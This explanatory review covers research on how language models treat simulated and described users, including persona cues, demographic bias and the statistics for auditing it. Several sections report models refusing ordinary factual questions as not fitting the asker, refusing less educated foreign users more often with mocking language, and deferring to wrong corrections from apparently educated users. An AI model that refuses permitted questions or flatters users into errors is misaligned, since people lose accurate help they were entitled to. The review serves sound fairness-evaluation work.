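### What models add when they play a person

Persona descriptions can differ from real people before anyone uses them to write a question. For *A Tale of Two Identities* (2026), Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues asked 126 people in the US six questions about themselves, such as what an average day was like. Three models from 2024 answered the same questions while playing people with matching traits. The 1,512 personas had four levels of detail, from race alone to a profile with age, gender, job, nationality and relationship status.

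Words like "heritage" and "resilience" stood out in the models' answers for minority groups, even when the models were given a full profile. People of every race wrote mainly about work, family and everyday life. The human answers also varied more in meaning, scoring 1.910 compared with 1.621 to 1.713 for the models. The published formula gives an average of about 1 at most, so these figures must be on a different scale, and only the comparison between them is useful.

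The models also made some groups more uniform than others. With only race specified, white personas scored 1.684, Asian personas 1.110, and American Indian or Alaska Native personas 1.101. Real people in all three groups scored between 1.86 and 1.92. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) likewise reports less varied self-descriptions for simulated nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern people. If a generator bases its questions on such descriptions, the simulated askers from these groups may have similar concerns.

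Survey research tests more directly whether a model can work out what someone thinks from their traits. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) had two small models answer 31 questions from the World Values Survey. The models answered as individual US respondents described by up to eight traits, such as age, education and religion, and also without a persona.

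The personas made almost no difference overall. Llama-2-13B matched the real person's answer 37.0% of the time without a persona and 36.6% with one, while Qwen3-4B went from 39.1% to 39.8%. Random guessing would match 27.3% of the time. The largest changes tended to be in groups with few respondents, where chance has the most influence.

Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, got better results from six models on four US and German surveys. For each survey question, they chose five facts about each respondent, including attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics. Personas brought the distribution of answers closer to that of real respondents than prompting without a persona did, regardless of how the facts were chosen. The match was better on questions that divided people.

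Taday Morocho and colleagues checked whether a model gave each individual's answer, while Fröhling and colleagues compared totals, which can match even if the model assigns answers to the wrong people. The second study is still useful for choosing traits, because facts that correlated with the answer in real survey data worked better than facts the model picked as important. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) reports that simulated opinions became more skewed as models wrote more of the persona.

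### When synthetic askers are worth using

Synthetic askers are cheap and avoid some privacy problems. Ventirozos and colleagues had to discard 257 live queries because screening found possible personal data, such as phone numbers and full postcodes. Synthetic askers also give the evaluator control, since they can ask the same question in nine styles, which real people don't naturally do.

The comparison is harder for rare groups. Bassignana and colleagues needed a second round of recruitment to find enough people at the top and bottom of the socioeconomic scale. A generator can produce any number of personas for any group, but they may be least accurate where real data is hardest to get. For example, *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) reports that model-generated personas of Bangladeshis did much worse than real people on culturally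 specific questions.

How much human data an evaluator needs depends on the claim they want to make. Someone who only wants to find faults can start without a representative sample. Giving the wrong pension age in answer to a clear question is a fault even if nobody has asked the question in those words. A few people from the group, or people who work with them, can say which of the questions the model got wrong are plausible.

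About 150 free-form questions may be enough to choose between generators or prompts. Ranking the car-search prompts on 156 questions gave almost exactly the same order as live traffic, but those questions came from only six annotators in one domain. It would be safer to collect one or two questions from each of 100 people, then check that the ranking holds when different people are left out.

To estimate what share of the generated questions are unfaithful, a reader needs a random sample of the whole set, including questions the tested model answered well. If the reader finds 10 unfaithful questions in a sample of 100, the true share is probably between 6% and 17%.

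Testing a claim that personas write like a particular group requires more people from that group. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether older people are more likely than younger people to mention being offline. If 100 people per group each contribute one question, the margin of error on the difference can be as large as 14 percentage points. With 400 per group, it is at most 7 points.

The evaluator can also check a gap in the tested model's scores by giving the model real questions from both groups. If the model gets about 80% right, 200 questions per group would be enough to measure the gap to within about 8 points. That could confirm a 20-point gap found with synthetic askers, but not a 3-point one. To estimate how often a live service gives wrong answers, the evaluator needs a sample of the questions its users ask.

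## Showing the persona to the tested model and measuring the change

Gwen, the 62-year-old in Cardiff who rarely goes online, could ask about her bus pass in the same words as anyone else. To test whether the model would answer her differently, the evaluator keeps the wording the same and adds a cue about who is asking. One cue can produce a large gap between two groups where another produces no gap, or a gap in the opposite direction.

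### Choosing a cue

The simplest cue is a stated trait, such as "I am 62 and I rarely go online." It is precise and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. But people seldom introduce a question this way, and a model may reasonably take the statement as a request to tailor its answer.

A name is more natural but conveys less. "Gwen" suggests a woman, probably Welsh, and nothing about the internet. In practice, a chatbot often has an earlier conversation with the person, but including one also brings in whatever they were talking about. Using dialect changes the question's wording, so a change in the answer could come from the wording or from the model's idea of the asker.

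The evaluator also has to decide whether to put the cue in the user's message or in the *system prompt*, the instructions that a chatbot's operator places before the conversation and that users usually don't see. A service that stores user profiles might put Gwen's age in the system prompt, whereas Gwen herself would mention it in a message.

### Six cues for the same ten personas

Weeber and colleagues put the same 1,666 questions to seven models using six persona cues. Four of the cues were a name or a stated trait, in either the system prompt or the user's message. The other two were earlier conversations, written by real people or by language models. Each of the ten personas had a single trait, either a gender (three options), a racial or ethnic group (four) or an age band (three). The eight tasks included medical advice, salary advice and judging who was in the wrong in disputes posted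 on Reddit. Each cue came in five versions, such as five different names, bringing the total to about 10.5 million responses.

The cues appear to agree, with correlations between them ranging from .91 to .96, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Correlations between different models were lower, at .68 to .88.

Weeber and colleagues then tested whether the personas got different results. Eight tasks and three kinds of trait make 24 comparisons for each cue. With traits stated in the user's message, 20 of the 24 showed a significant difference. With human conversations 9 did, and with names in the system prompt only 1 did. The size of the gaps also depended on the cue:

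| Gap between groups | Trait in message | Trait in system prompt | Human conversation | Name in system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to seek medical help, 55+ minus 18–34 | 13.1 points | 10.5 points | 0.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Suggested salary, 55+ minus 18–34 | $7,849 | $5,286 | −$177 | $78 |
| Agreement with Reddit verdict, White minus Black | 4.0 points | 1.1 points | −1.2 points | 0.1 points |

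All three gaps of more than a point in the last row are significant, and one has the opposite sign. An evaluator would conclude that the model judges disputes more accurately for White users if they stated the trait, but less accurately if they used real conversations.

The number of statistically significant results is a rougher guide than the sizes of the gaps. The Reddit task alone produced up to 52,500 answers per persona, enough that a gap of about a point can be significant. A large gap isn't necessarily a fault. Sending older people to a doctor more often may be sensible, although doctors had checked that the right answers to these medical questions didn't depend on who was asking.

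It isn't clear whether a persona cue has a stronger effect in the system prompt or in the user's message. Weeber and colleagues found larger differences with cues in the user's message, perhaps because it comes later. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, found more bias when the information was in the system prompt. They tested six commercial models on different tasks, such as describing a demographic group to a reader from another group, so both results may be right. It makes sense to put the cue where the deployed system would have it.

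### Which matters more, the group or the cue?

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison with 14.8 million prompts and three models, including GPT-5.2. The prompts asked for advice on health, salaries and the law, with cues that marked the asker as Black or White and as male or female. The cues were names, stated traits, earlier conversations and African American Vernacular English. A model translated the questions into this dialect, and a native speaker checked the translations.

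For each question, Tonneau and colleagues measured how far a cue shifted the answer from the no-cue answer. These shifts correlated at about .98 between Black and White askers with the same kind of cue, but at only about .66 between different kinds of cue for askers from the same group. Dialect had the lowest correlation with the other cues, at about .49.

Both headline figures may be too high because every shift is measured from the same baseline, so a chance error in the baseline moves all the shifts together. Even if no cue had any effect, subtracting the baseline from two averages, each as noisy as the baseline, would make the results correlate at about .5. The correlation would approach 1 if the averages covered dozens of names and the baseline only a few answers, as they did here. But the problem affects both figures, so the gap between them still suggests that the cue mattered more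 than the group.

The average answers show the same pattern. In a repeated subsample of the health questions, GPT-5.2 advised people to seek care between 72% and 92% of the time, depending on the condition. In the main experiment, the rate for Black askers was between 0.7% below and 7.7% above the rate for White askers with the same cue.

The direction of the racial gap also changed with the cue. In eight of the nine task-model pairs, at least two cues produced gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The result from a single cue would have differed from the result for the majority of cues 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

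Some of these reversals are too small to matter. For GPT-5.2's salary advice, the ratio of Black to White results ranged from 0.999 to 1.018 across cues, so the lowest ratio was only a tenth of a percent below equality. The reversal was larger for its legal advice, where the ratios ranged from 0.959 to 1.024.

### How cues can correlate and still contradict each other

A correlation shows whether the questions that get more yes answers under one cue also get more under another. It is hardly affected by a small shift that applies to every question, which is exactly what a comparison of groups is looking for. In this invented example, the figures are the percentage of yes answers:

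| Cue and asker | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated age, younger | 10 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 50 |
| Stated age, older | 14 | 44 | 64 | 94 | 54 |
| Name, younger | 12 | 42 | 62 | 92 | 52 |
| Name, older | 10 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 50 |

Although any two rows have a correlation of exactly 1, stating the age puts older askers 4 points ahead, while using a name puts them 2 points behind.

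Weeber and colleagues correlated the raw answers, so their high figures partly reflect questions that get a yes from nearly every model, whoever asks. Tonneau and colleagues subtracted the baseline first, which removes most of that agreement and helps explain why their figure for different cues is lower. To find out whether two cues support the same conclusion, an evaluator should compare the gaps between groups directly.

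### Why the cues have different effects

Tonneau and colleagues looked at two explanations. One is that some cues reveal much more than others. They asked each model to guess the asker's race from the prompt. GPT-5.2 recognised a Black asker 99% of the time from a statement, 9% to 36% of the time from a name (depending on the list of names), 10% from dialect and less than 1% from an earlier conversation. If a test with names finds no difference, the model may not have recognised the trait.

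The other explanation is that cues change the prompt in other ways. Questions without a cue had an average reading grade of about 6. Adding a conversation made the whole prompt four to seven times as long and raised its grade to about 11, while dialect lowered the grade slightly. OLMo2 never predicted from dialect that an asker was Black, yet dialect shifted its average results by 4% to 8%, depending on the task. Wording can therefore change an answer even if the model, when asked, doesn't link that wording to a group.

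In a regression, reading grade predicted the answers in all nine pairings of task and model, and the race that the model guessed predicted them in seven. The guessed race usually had a larger effect than the race the cue was meant to convey. But with this many prompts, even very weak predictors are statistically significant, and the predictors in this regression explained less than 5% of the variation in LLaMA-3.1's health and legal advice. Reading grade may also be a proxy for length or topic.

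Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting the results for each. Before running the full test, an evaluator can also repeat their check by asking the model to guess the trait from each cue.

### Setting up the comparison

Each question should go to the model in a fresh conversation for each condition: no cue, each value of the trait, and a placebo, such as "I am 62 and I have a blue front door" in place of "I am 62 and I rarely go online." The placebo is needed because adding any text can change an answer. In the study by Weeber and colleagues, every cue lowered agreement with the Reddit verdicts compared with no persona, by up to seven points. The testing software that Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Instability Floors* includes a sham attribute for this reason.

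Each cue also needs several versions. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, had models rate the pain of patients who differed only in race and sex. When names conveyed these traits, Gemma 3 rated the other groups' pain 0.13 points higher on a ten-point scale than that of a White man called Greg Baker. Compared with a White man called Todd Walsh, the difference was 0.01 points. An evaluator who tested only "Greg Baker" could have mistaken an effect of that particular name for an effect of race.

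The question has to allow the persona to affect the answer. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in each case, and two of the four models copied it every time. No persona could have changed those answers, so the researchers removed the rating.

Everything except the persona should stay the same, including the order of any answer options. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, a 2026 audit of demographic bias, reversing the order of the options changed 38% to 73% of some small models' answers, far more than repeating the run did. It also helps to mix prompts with and without personas in the same run, because a company can update a hosted model between runs on separate days.

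### Measuring the noise floor

The *noise floor* is how often the model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same. The evaluator measures it by sending the same prompt repeatedly.

Bellibatlu and colleagues ran an AI agent ten times on each of 16 invented medical cases. With identical input, its decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. The rate was 2.2% for whether to send the patient to intensive care, but 17.9% for whether to advise caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Before attributing a change to the persona, an evaluator therefore needs to measure this rate for each model and kind of question, and can't rely on a figure from another study.

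A *flip rate*, the share of answers that change when the persona changes, only makes sense next to this floor, and even then it is a poor measure of small effects. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability *p* without the persona and *q* with it. The expected flip rate is

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = ½[2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*q*(1 − *q*)] + (*p* − *q*)².

The part in square brackets is the sum of the two conditions' noise floors, so half of it is their average. The persona adds only the square of its effect. If accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, the noise floors are 32% and 37.5%, which average 34.75%, and the flip rate is 35%, so the five-point drop adds only 0.25 points. A flip rate close to the floor is therefore weak evidence that the persona has no effect, and the evaluator also has to check whether the changes mostly go in one direction.

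At temperature 0, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer gave identical answers every time, but a hosted model's answers still differed in 2.3% of comparisons. If the deployed system uses a higher temperature, testing at 0 can also exaggerate or hide a persona's effect. A persona that lowers the chance of a correct yes from 51% to 49% changes the answer every time at temperature 0, though users would hardly notice the difference. A drop from 95% to 60% doesn't change it at all. The test should use the same settings as the deployed system.

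### Scoring parts of the answer separately

A single grade can hide changes that offset each other. If the model gives Gwen shorter sentences but leaves out how to apply offline, a judge model might raise the grade for clarity and lower it by the same amount for the omission. The evaluator should score facts, difficulty, tone and refusals separately, then assess each change according to what the trait was supposed to affect. The judge should see the answer and the answer key but not the persona, since the persona could influence its grade.

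Evaluators can easily drop refusals by accident, which can hide a persona's effect. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right without a persona. With a persona, it refuses 50 questions, including 40 it would have got right, and gets 760 of the other 950 right. An evaluator who drops the refusals will report 80% in both conditions. Young and Matthews counted the unusable answers for each group of patients and checked that no group had more than chance would explain.

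One answer per condition gives very little information about properties of free text such as tone. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) recommends comparing the whole distribution of answers that a model gives to each version of a prompt.

### Testing a drop in accuracy

Suppose the evaluator scores one answer to each of 1,000 questions, first without a persona and then with it:

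| | Right with persona | Wrong with persona | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without persona | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Wrong without persona | 35 | 165 | 200 |
| Total | 775 | 225 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 77.5%. *McNemar's test* ignores the 905 questions with the same result in both conditions and looks at the 95 where the result changed. If the persona makes no difference, about half of these should go each way. The test statistic is

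(60 − 35)² / (60 + 35) = 625 / 95 = 6.6,

which corresponds to a *p*-value of about .01. In other words, if the persona had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a hundred tests.

Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, as in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026). That gives 6.1 and a *p*-value of .014. When few results change, it is better to calculate the probability exactly, as for coin tosses. *MRI-Eval* (2026) does this when fewer than 25 results change.

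An evaluator with only the two totals would have to compare 80% with 77.5% as if they came from separate sets of questions. The *p*-value would be about .17, and the drop would look like chance. Most questions are easy or hard regardless of who asks them, and an unpaired test counts these differences in difficulty as noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing results question by question for the same reason.

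The noise floor is still useful. Suppose two runs without a persona disagree on 90 of the 1,000 questions, 46 one way and 44 the other. The persona changed 95 results, barely more than repetition did, but those changes split 60 to 35 instead of almost evenly.

When the model answers each question several times, the evaluator can average the answers within each condition and then take the difference between conditions for each question. To test the average difference, a program randomly reverses the signs of the per-question differences many times and counts how often the resulting average is at least as large as the observed one. Treating five answers to each of 1,000 questions as 5,000 separate questions would exaggerate the evidence.

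Collecting more answers to the same questions can't make up for having too few questions. Young and Matthews wrote six cases, and six differences have only 2⁶ = 64 combinations of signs. Even if every case shifted in the same direction, the two-sided *p*-value could not be lower than 2/64, or about .03.

### Showing that a persona makes no difference

A test can find no significant difference because there isn't one or because the test is too small. Before seeing the results, an evaluator who wants to support a claim of invariance chooses an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference that would not matter. The evaluator then usually calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks that all of it lies within the margin. This amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one ruling out a larger drop and one ruling out a larger rise.

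The next table uses a margin of 3 points and exact *p*-values. The first row is the example above.

| Questions | Right only without persona | Right only with persona | Drop in points | *p* | 90% interval | Within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 35 | 2.5 | .01 | 0.9 to 4.1 | No |
| 1,000 | 50 | 45 | 0.5 | .68 | −1.1 to 2.1 | Yes |
| 200 | 12 | 7 | 2.5 | .36 | −1.1 to 6.1 | No |
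| 200 | 10 | 9 | 0.5 | 1.00 | −3.1 to 4.1 | No |

The third row has the same drop as the first, but the drop isn't statistically significant because the test used only a fifth as many questions. An evaluator who reported "no significant difference" would overlook a possible drop of six points. Only the second row supports the claim that the persona makes no important difference.

If the persona really has no effect and about 9.5% of results change, as here, the evaluator needs roughly 900 questions for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 3 points. A margin of 1 point would require about 8,100 questions.

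The margin should depend on the consequences of a wrong answer. A margin of 3 points might be acceptable for questions about opening hours but not for whether someone with chest pain should call an ambulance. A difference can also be statistically significant and within the margin. With a margin of 5 points, the drop in the first row would be real but too small to matter by the evaluator's own standard, set beforehand.

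Young and Matthews used margins for their second study, which tested 24 set-ups of 17 models. On 50 cases written by a clinician, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were within a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale. This is good evidence that race and sex made little difference to those ratings. The evidence was weaker for opioid offers, where only 170 of 238 differences were within 5 percentage points. Many set-ups also offered an opioid to nearly every patient, which left little room for a difference to appear.

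### Correcting for many comparisons

An evaluator who compares ten personas with the baseline on four scores runs 40 tests. If no persona has any effect, about two tests will be significant at the 5% level by chance, and the chance of at least one is 87% if the tests are independent. The same problem affects the single significant result that Weeber and colleagues found for names in the system prompt. They used a 1% level, but across 24 independent tests there would still be a 21% chance of at least one false positive.

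*Holm's method* limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. The evaluator sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest. With 40 tests, the smallest has to be at most .05/40, or .00125, the next at most .05/39, and so on until one fails. The *p*-value of .01 from McNemar's test would be convincing if that comparison were the only one planned, but not if it were the smallest of 40 *p*-values.

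The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* is less strict. The evaluator ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest one that is no greater than .05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. The evaluator then accepts that result and every result with a smaller *p*-value. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted results should be false alarms. This method suits a broad search for problems that the evaluator will test again with new questions.

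Young and Matthews used both methods on 1,386 comparisons. Only 25 had a *p*-value below .05, although chance alone could have produced up to about 69 on average. None remained significant when they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg method across the whole study. Six remained significant when they applied Holm's method separately to each group of seven comparisons, and all six were higher pain ratings or more opioid offers for Black patients. Whether the audit found any racial difference therefore depends on which comparisons count as one group, so the evaluator should decide that before collecting answers.

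## What happens when the model is told who is asking

Several language models from 2024 and 2025 answered fewer factual questions correctly when a description of the asker came before the question, even though the right answer was the same for everyone. The loss ranged from nothing to more than half of the correct answers, depending on the model, the questions and the description. Descriptions also changed the advice models gave. It is less clear whether the models were reacting to the kind of person described or just to an odd, irrelevant sentence.

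### Five sets of questions with fixed answers

Akpinar and colleagues took their questions from five existing datasets:

- TriviaQA: general-knowledge questions with short answers
- SimpleQA: short factual questions, most of which the models got wrong
- PubMedQA: biomedical research questions to answer with yes, no or maybe
- GPQA: multiple-choice science questions written by experts
- TabFact: statements to check against a Wikipedia table

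They sampled up to 1,000 questions from each dataset and removed any that might depend on opinion, keeping only those that both a trained classifier and Claude Sonnet 3.5 rated objective. This removed 19% of the PubMedQA sample and no more than 2% of the others.

The researchers then put a short description of the asker before each question. A matched persona described someone likely to ask that question. For a question about where Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine, the matched persona was a trainee chronobiologist writing a thesis on the pioneers of the field. The researchers drew unrelated personas, such as an aspiring shipbroker, at random from Persona Hub. The tested models wrote all the personas except the random ones, so different models saw different matched personas.

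The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of the datasets:

| Model | PubMedQA, no persona | Matched | Unrelated | SimpleQA, no persona | Matched | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 40.2 | 47.6 | 18.1 | 12.2 | 12.9 | 5.1 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.0 | 48.2 | 36.0 | 13.1 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 53.2 | 55.0 | 44.1 | 31.5 | 34.3 | 31.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 39.9 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
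| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.4 | 50.8 | 45.1 | 22.2 | 23.2 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.1 | 47.8 | 41.8 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 27.3 |

On PubMedQA, unrelated personas significantly lowered the accuracy of all six models by McNemar's test. Matched personas raised accuracy for five of the six, significantly for three. Across all 30 pairings of model and dataset, unrelated personas caused 11 significant drops, none on GPQA.

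Claude Sonnet 3 scored 18.1%, well below the 33% that random guessing among three options would average. It must often have given no usable answer, because becoming less sure of the facts would not by itself push the score below chance.

These figures probably understate how much a persona can change the answers in a plain chat, because Akpinar and colleagues used a system prompt throughout that a deployed chatbot may not have. The two-sentence prompt told the model that it was an objective question-answering assistant and should be accurate, clear and concise. They added it after comparing Claude models with and without it. Without the prompt, unrelated personas changed Sonnet 3's accuracy on SimpleQA by 89% of its original value and Sonnet 3.5's by 22%. With it, the changes were 58% and 0.3%.

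### How the answers went wrong

To find out why accuracy changed, a researcher and a Claude model sorted 2,000 cases where the answer was right with an unrelated persona and wrong without one, or the reverse. In 868 of them, the model claimed not to know something it had answered without the persona. In 565, it said the question didn't fit the asker, and in 206 it refused to answer for that reason. For example, when a Colombian swimmer asked which boat builder invented the hovercraft, a model replied that the question didn't seem related to swimming. Without the persona, it had named Christopher Cockerell.

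Some refusals were on ethical grounds. When a safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli, the model refused to help with safecracking. In 35 cases, the model confused the asker's identity with its own. For example, when an orthodontist asked which river flows through the Iron Gate, it said that its own knowledge was focused on dentistry and didn't name the river.

The categories overlap, and the sample pools all six models, so the counts don't show how often any one model fails in each way. Many of these failures are refusals, which may do less harm than wrong facts, since the swimmer knows to look elsewhere.

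### Reading level, authority and credulity

Akpinar and colleagues also gave three Claude models personas that differed in a particular trait, such as reading level, but still suited the question. Sonnet 3 got 40.8% of PubMedQA questions right for advanced readers and 31.0% for readers at the lowest level. On GPQA, Sonnet 3.5 got 53.8% right for advanced readers and 48.5% for those at the lowest level. But the gap between the highest and lowest reading levels was significant in only 3 of the 15 pairings of model and dataset, and never with Haiku 3.5.

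The personas also differed in more than reading level. For the question about Aschoff, the advanced reader was a circadian rhythm researcher, and the lowest-level reader was a young student who liked learning about famous doctors. The gap could come from age or expertise. To isolate reading level, an evaluator would need to describe the same adult twice, changing only how well they read.

Some changes in style count as adaptation. Weaker readers got simpler language, and Sonnet 3.5 gave them more examples. Askers with more authority got more complex language. The evidence for these changes is weaker than the evidence on accuracy, because the judge model, Sonnet 3.5, was one of the tested models and saw the persona when it rated the style. Some simplification was harmful, as the Sonnet models sometimes sent weaker readers to easier material and got the facts wrong.

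The asker's authority had no consistent effect on accuracy. Sonnet 3 scored higher for senior experts than for novices on GPQA (37.8% against 33.0%) but lower on PubMedQA (44.6% against 49.2%).

The person's credulity had much larger effects, even on Sonnet 3.5, the most capable of the three models. Its accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 31.5% to 14.5% for people who believed whatever they read, and to 16.0% for people who demanded evidence for everything. A random persona had made no difference to this model on the same questions, so an evaluator who tested only random personas would have called it robust. One possible reason for the drop is that both descriptions raise the issue of whether a claim can be trusted, which may make the model less willing to commit to an answer.

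### Education, English and country of origin

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested traits that matter more for fairness. They put a first-person biography before 1,000 school science questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which includes many questions about common misconceptions. All the questions were multiple choice, and they ran each experiment four times. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, which date from early 2024 and are long outdated.

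In one experiment, pairs of biographies differed in education but had the same hobbies and other details, in very similar language. These were the percentages of correct answers on SciQ:

| Asker | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, highly educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| American, little education | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
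| Iranian, little education | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

GPT-4's scores hardly changed. Claude lost a few points for the American with little education and 26 points for the Iranian with little education, far more than it lost for either trait alone. Llama 3 scored lower with every biography, and lower for the highly educated American than for the less educated one.

Another experiment used anonymised biographies of real PhD students, adapted to describe people from the US, Iran and China. With these, only Claude did significantly worse on SciQ, and only for the Iranians. With biographies of less educated people from the same countries, all three models did worse on SciQ. GPT-4 lost two or three points, while Claude scored about 92% for the Americans, 84% for the Chinese and 80% for the Iranians.

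All three models also scored significantly lower on TruthfulQA when the asker wasn't a native English speaker. On SciQ, the drops for Claude and Llama 3 were significant only at the 10% level. GPT-4 wrote the non-native speakers' biographies in the first person as someone who "speaks poor English", so the models may have reacted to the writing as well as to the stated trait. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) varies only the wording of the prompt.

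Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign askers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The other two models refused fewer than 2% whoever was asking. Poole-Dayan and her co-authors read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users and in fewer than 1% of its refusals to highly educated ones. Some imitated broken English or a rural accent.

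Claude also withheld answers on certain topics, such as anatomy, drugs and nuclear power, from less educated users from Iran or Russia. According to Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who's asking*, Claude declined to discuss nuclear bombs with a less educated Russian user but answered the same question correctly for a highly educated user.

On TruthfulQA, GPT-4 and Llama 3 did significantly worse for less educated users, but only on the questions designed to attract a false belief. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings could contribute to this, if raters who know little about a topic prefer answers that confirm what they believe. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

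### Advice, grading and stories

Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, seem at first to contradict these results. They gave four models 1,800 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, with personas that varied by sex, ethnicity and type of migrant. Only five of the 720 comparisons between personas were statistically significant, and only two remained so after correction for multiple tests.

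But these were role personas. The system prompt, "You are a female", assigned a gender to the model and didn't tell it who was asking. Each comparison also covered only 100 questions, too few to detect a difference of a few points. The result is therefore weak evidence about how accurately the models answer different people.

The study's other two experiments did describe the asker. In one, the user gave an answer to an MMLU question and asked whether it was correct. In every subject where the difference between men and women was significant, the model accepted women's answers more often. It did so even when the answers were wrong, which could leave women with more uncorrected mistakes.

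In the other experiment, the user asked what salary to request for a job in Denver. The researchers collected 30 answers for every combination of persona, field and seniority. They found significant differences in 111 of 400 comparisons, while chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5% level. Where the suggested salaries differed by sex, the models tended to suggest less to women. When the researchers combined traits, the models suggested significantly more to a male Asian expatriate than to a female Hispanic refugee in 35 of 40 tests.

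A model that can identify the right option in a multiple-choice question has little room to adjust its answer. A request for salary advice has no single right answer, so even a slight influence from the persona can change the recommended figure. Stating an age also changed salary advice in the experiment by Weeber and colleagues. An evaluator who tests only factual questions could miss most of a persona's effects.

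Questions like these are a small part of what people ask chatbots. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) studied ordinary use by replaying real ChatGPT requests with the user's name changed. They tested six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-mini. They had GPT-4o compare the answers and judge whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype.

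Random variation can look like a stereotype. Suppose the model suggests a teaching project half the time and an engineering project half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get teaching and the man engineering, and in another quarter the reverse will happen. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the reverse cases, which gives zero here. They also hid from the judge which answer had gone to whom. When the judge had this information, it rated almost any difference as harmful, even if the researchers swapped the labels on the answers.

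The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% in a random sample of chats. It was higher when users asked for a story, at more than 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and less than 1% for the other models. GPT-4o mini's answers did not differ significantly in quality, including accuracy, by gender or race. The final versions of several models had stereotype rates 3 to 12 times lower than versions from before reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers.

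These results suggest that a user's name rarely changed ChatGPT's answers in a harmful way. A stated trait could still have a larger effect, because names often give a model little information about the person, as the comparisons of cues showed.

### When the educated user is wrong

A small experiment described in a forum post, *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated*, found a case where it hurts if the model thinks the asker is well educated, although the studies by Akpinar and Poole-Dayan might suggest that this always helps. Llama-2-13b-chat had correctly solved a school maths problem, and the user then insisted on a wrong answer without giving a reason.

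Earlier research had found a pattern in the model's internal activity that tracks its estimate of the user's education. The experimenter pushed that activity in one direction or the other instead of stating the user's education. A later version of the test reversed the situation, so the user was correcting a real mistake.

| Model's belief about the user | Accepted a wrong correction | Accepted a valid correction |
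|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62% | 86% |
| Educated | 97% | 99.5% |
| Uneducated | 39% | 64% |

A push of the same size in a meaningless direction made almost no difference, so the effect was specific to education.

Deferring to a knowledgeable user can be sensible, as one commenter argued, but with a supposedly educated user the model barely distinguished valid corrections from wrong ones. Normally it accepted valid corrections 24 points more often than wrong ones, but with this user the gap was 2.5 points. With a supposedly uneducated user the gap was 25 points, but the model rejected more than a third of that user's valid corrections.

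This result comes from one very old model on one task, and the experiment changed the model's internal activity instead of telling it that the user has a degree. It is mainly useful for suggesting a test that states the asker's education, has the asker dispute the answer, and includes both right and wrong objections. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) describes related behaviour when the prompt says that someone else endorses an answer. Wrong endorsements lowered accuracy more as the endorser's expertise rose, from a drop of 0.019 at the lowest level to 0.356 at the highest.

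### Newer models

No published study seems to have repeated the Akpinar or Poole-Dayan experiments on models released in 2026, so it is unclear whether current models still answer factual questions less accurately for people with little education or poor English.

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the closest test of factual accuracy. It compared answers with and without a user profile that listed ten attributes, such as age, education, health and preferences. For GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the profile lowered accuracy by at most 4.3% on questions adapted from three benchmarks of mathematics, common sense and academic knowledge.

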